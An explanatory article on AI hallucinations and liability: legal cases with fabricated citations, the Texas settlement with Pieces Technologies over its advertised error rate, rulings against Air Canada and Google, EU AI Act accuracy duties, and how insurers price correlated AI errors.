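Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists legal cases in which AI produced false material. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. The database had 1,174 cases in March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026). By October it had 2,203, 1,264 of them from 2026, Demir reports. The true number is probably much higher, and the law professor Eugene Volokh suspects that thousands of cases escape notice.

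The rise shows that people keep missing the errors. It could happen without models getting worse, since more people use them for legal work and courts have learned to look for the errors. In 933 of the 2,203 cases, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it didn't support. A promise that every citation leads to a real document would not prevent this.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the people responsible for errors in these briefs used ordinary chatbots, especially ChatGPT. Specialist tools seem more reliable but can still make errors. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

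Invented cases can also end up in court orders. In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador, one lawyer cited two fictitious cases. The opposing firm didn't notice and repeated them in a draft order, which the judge signed. In October, an appeals court took a lawsuit away from a federal judge in Mississippi whose clerk had used AI to draft an order. The order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted made-up legislation, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

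When AI introduces errors into a brief, courts penalize the lawyer, not the developer. In May, a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over a brief written with Claude and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The lawyer knew that an earlier draft contained fabricated quotes, asked Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it.

### One severe error in 100,000

An error in a hospital record may be harder to notice than an invented citation, and may do more harm. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, it settled with the Texas Attorney General, whose investigation had found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

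The rule of three shows how much evidence such a claim needs. For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

independent summaries without finding a single severe hallucination. If they found one, they would need about 474,000.

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That was enough to check the advertised rate of severe hallucinations, but the total doesn't show how many summaries were tested. Even at the advertised rate, about 54 would contain a severe hallucination, and hospitals might never discover most of those. A company can also lower the rate by defining "severe" more narrowly.

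Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* reports that the advertising suggested the software would write notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Such advertising could make a rare error more dangerous, because it encourages staff to rely on the software instead of checking its work.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. Under the five-year settlement, the company must define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculates the figure. Texas did not need a new AI law because it relied on an existing ban on deceptive trade practices. This suggests that any company advertising a precise error rate should be able to show how it got the number.

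### What the companies advertise and what they disclaim

Frontier developers rarely advertise an error rate like the one Pieces used. They describe their products in more general terms and tell customers in their contracts not to rely on the answers.

- **OpenAI.** When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. OpenAI's terms say people should not treat the output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice.
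- **Anthropic.** The company has described Claude as "trained to be safe, accurate, and secure". Its consumer terms tell users to confirm the accuracy of answers independently before relying on them.
- **Microsoft.** Microsoft promotes Copilot as a helpful companion for everyday tasks. Its consumer terms of October 2025 said that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that people should not rely on it for important advice.
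- **Google.** In June 2026, Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews were accurate, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google's terms for generative AI have told people not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a product can be right most of the time and still be unsafe to rely on. But the advertising gives people a reason to trust the answers, and under the terms they bear any losses if the answers are wrong.

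By early 2024, each of the four companies had promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output, under certain conditions. These promises don't cover false answers. Copyright lawsuits against customers are probably rare enough for a developer to afford, and filters can reduce the risk. Wrong answers happen every day, and the loss from each depends on how the customer uses it, which the developer can't see or control.

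### Who pays when an answer is wrong

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and courts don't always accept a warning as a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline didn't accept claims made after travel.

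Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another.

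The legal standard was reasonable care, not perfection. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore win a similar case. Air Canada had to pay because it put the chatbot on its website. It might have tried to recover the money from whoever supplied the software, but suppliers' contracts often limit such claims.

A German court went further in a case about people who had never used the product. When someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", the AI Overview answered "yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. Google's model had confused the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages made the connection, and the first source listed didn't mention the publisher.

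On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a related company or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. Ordinary search results point to what others have written, so German law protects search engines unless someone reports an obvious violation. But the court decided that an AI Overview was Google's own statement, because the model wrote new sentences and drew conclusions that its sources didn't contain.

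Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it. It also observed that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source themselves, which is a good answer to a company that advertises convenience but relies on its customers to be cautious.

The ruling doesn't necessarily make Google liable for every false sentence as soon as it appears. The court considered whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, but didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit that duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

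An American court treated warnings more favourably. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned about errors and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Unlike Google's overview, the false statement reached only one person, who quickly found out it was wrong.

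### What Article 15 requires

Courts decide who pays for an error after it happens, while the European Union's AI Act sets requirements that some systems must meet before anyone sells them. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety functions in machinery. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. The seller must state that level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

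The law sets no minimum accuracy percentage. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on what current technology can achieve, so a system that makes mistakes can still comply. Under Article 13, the instructions must also explain known circumstances that could make the system less accurate. This explanation may be more useful than the overall figure, since a hiring tool that is 95% accurate overall might be much less accurate for applicants with foreign qualifications.

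Most ordinary chatbot answers fall outside Article 15, because its duty depends on the system's intended use. A tool meant to help judges research and interpret the law can count as high-risk, but a similar tool for law firms usually doesn't.

The duty doesn't apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

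### How an error rate becomes a premium

A company that can't eliminate errors may be able to insure against them. Suppose a business uses a model to read 100,000 invoices a year, and each serious misreading costs $500. If the model makes one serious error in 10,000, the expected loss is

100,000 × 0.0001 × $500 = $5,000 a year

If the insurer needs 30% of the premium for expenses and profit, it charges $5,000 / 0.7, or about $7,100.

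The insurer first has to believe the vendor's claimed error rate. If the vendor has run only 3,000 tests without an error, the rule of three can't rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, the expected loss would be $50,000 and the premium about $71,000. An insurer would probably charge between that premium and the one for the lower error rate. With 30,000 error-free tests, the vendor could support the lower rate, so more testing can reduce the price of a guarantee.

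Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered insurance for AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. Typically, a vendor promises its customer a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes the customer if the model falls short. Armilla began offering a similar policy through the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025. The *Financial Times* illustrated this policy with the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

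Such a policy mainly insures against changes in the documents the model processes. Suppose a vendor promises no more than 500 errors in 10,000 documents and pays $20 for each extra one. If the true error rate is 4% and the errors are independent, the model will make about 400 errors, give or take 20, and chance alone will almost never push the total above 500. But if customers start using a new invoice format and the rate doubles to 8%, the vendor will owe about 300 × $20 = $6,000. If there is a 5% chance of that each year, the expected cost is $300 a year. The insurer therefore needs to know how the customers' documents might change, as well as how the model did on last year's.

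### Why shared errors are hard to insure

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year because of an AI error. The insurer expects 100 claims, totaling $10 million. If it collects $13 million, it can pay 130 claims. With independent losses, claims would exceed 130 in fewer than one year in 500.

Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that an update introduces a fault that affects every one of them. Each business faces the same risk as before, and the insurer's expected loss is still $10 million. But if the fault occurs, all the businesses make claims in the same year, for a total of $1 billion, and the $13 million in premiums would cover 1.3% of it.

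Real losses would fall somewhere between these two cases. If n customers each have a probability p of a loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation of the number of claims is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

This is about 10 claims with no correlation, but a correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 100, as large as the expected number of claims. An insurer that overlooked such a weak correlation would badly underestimate the reserves it needed.

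Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI from their coverage. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one developer's mistake.

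An insurer can limit its losses by capping the total it will pay for any single fault, or by covering only the model version it tested. It can also insure customers who use models from different developers, although those models may still make some of the same mistakes. With a cap, customers would get only part of their money back after a widespread failure.
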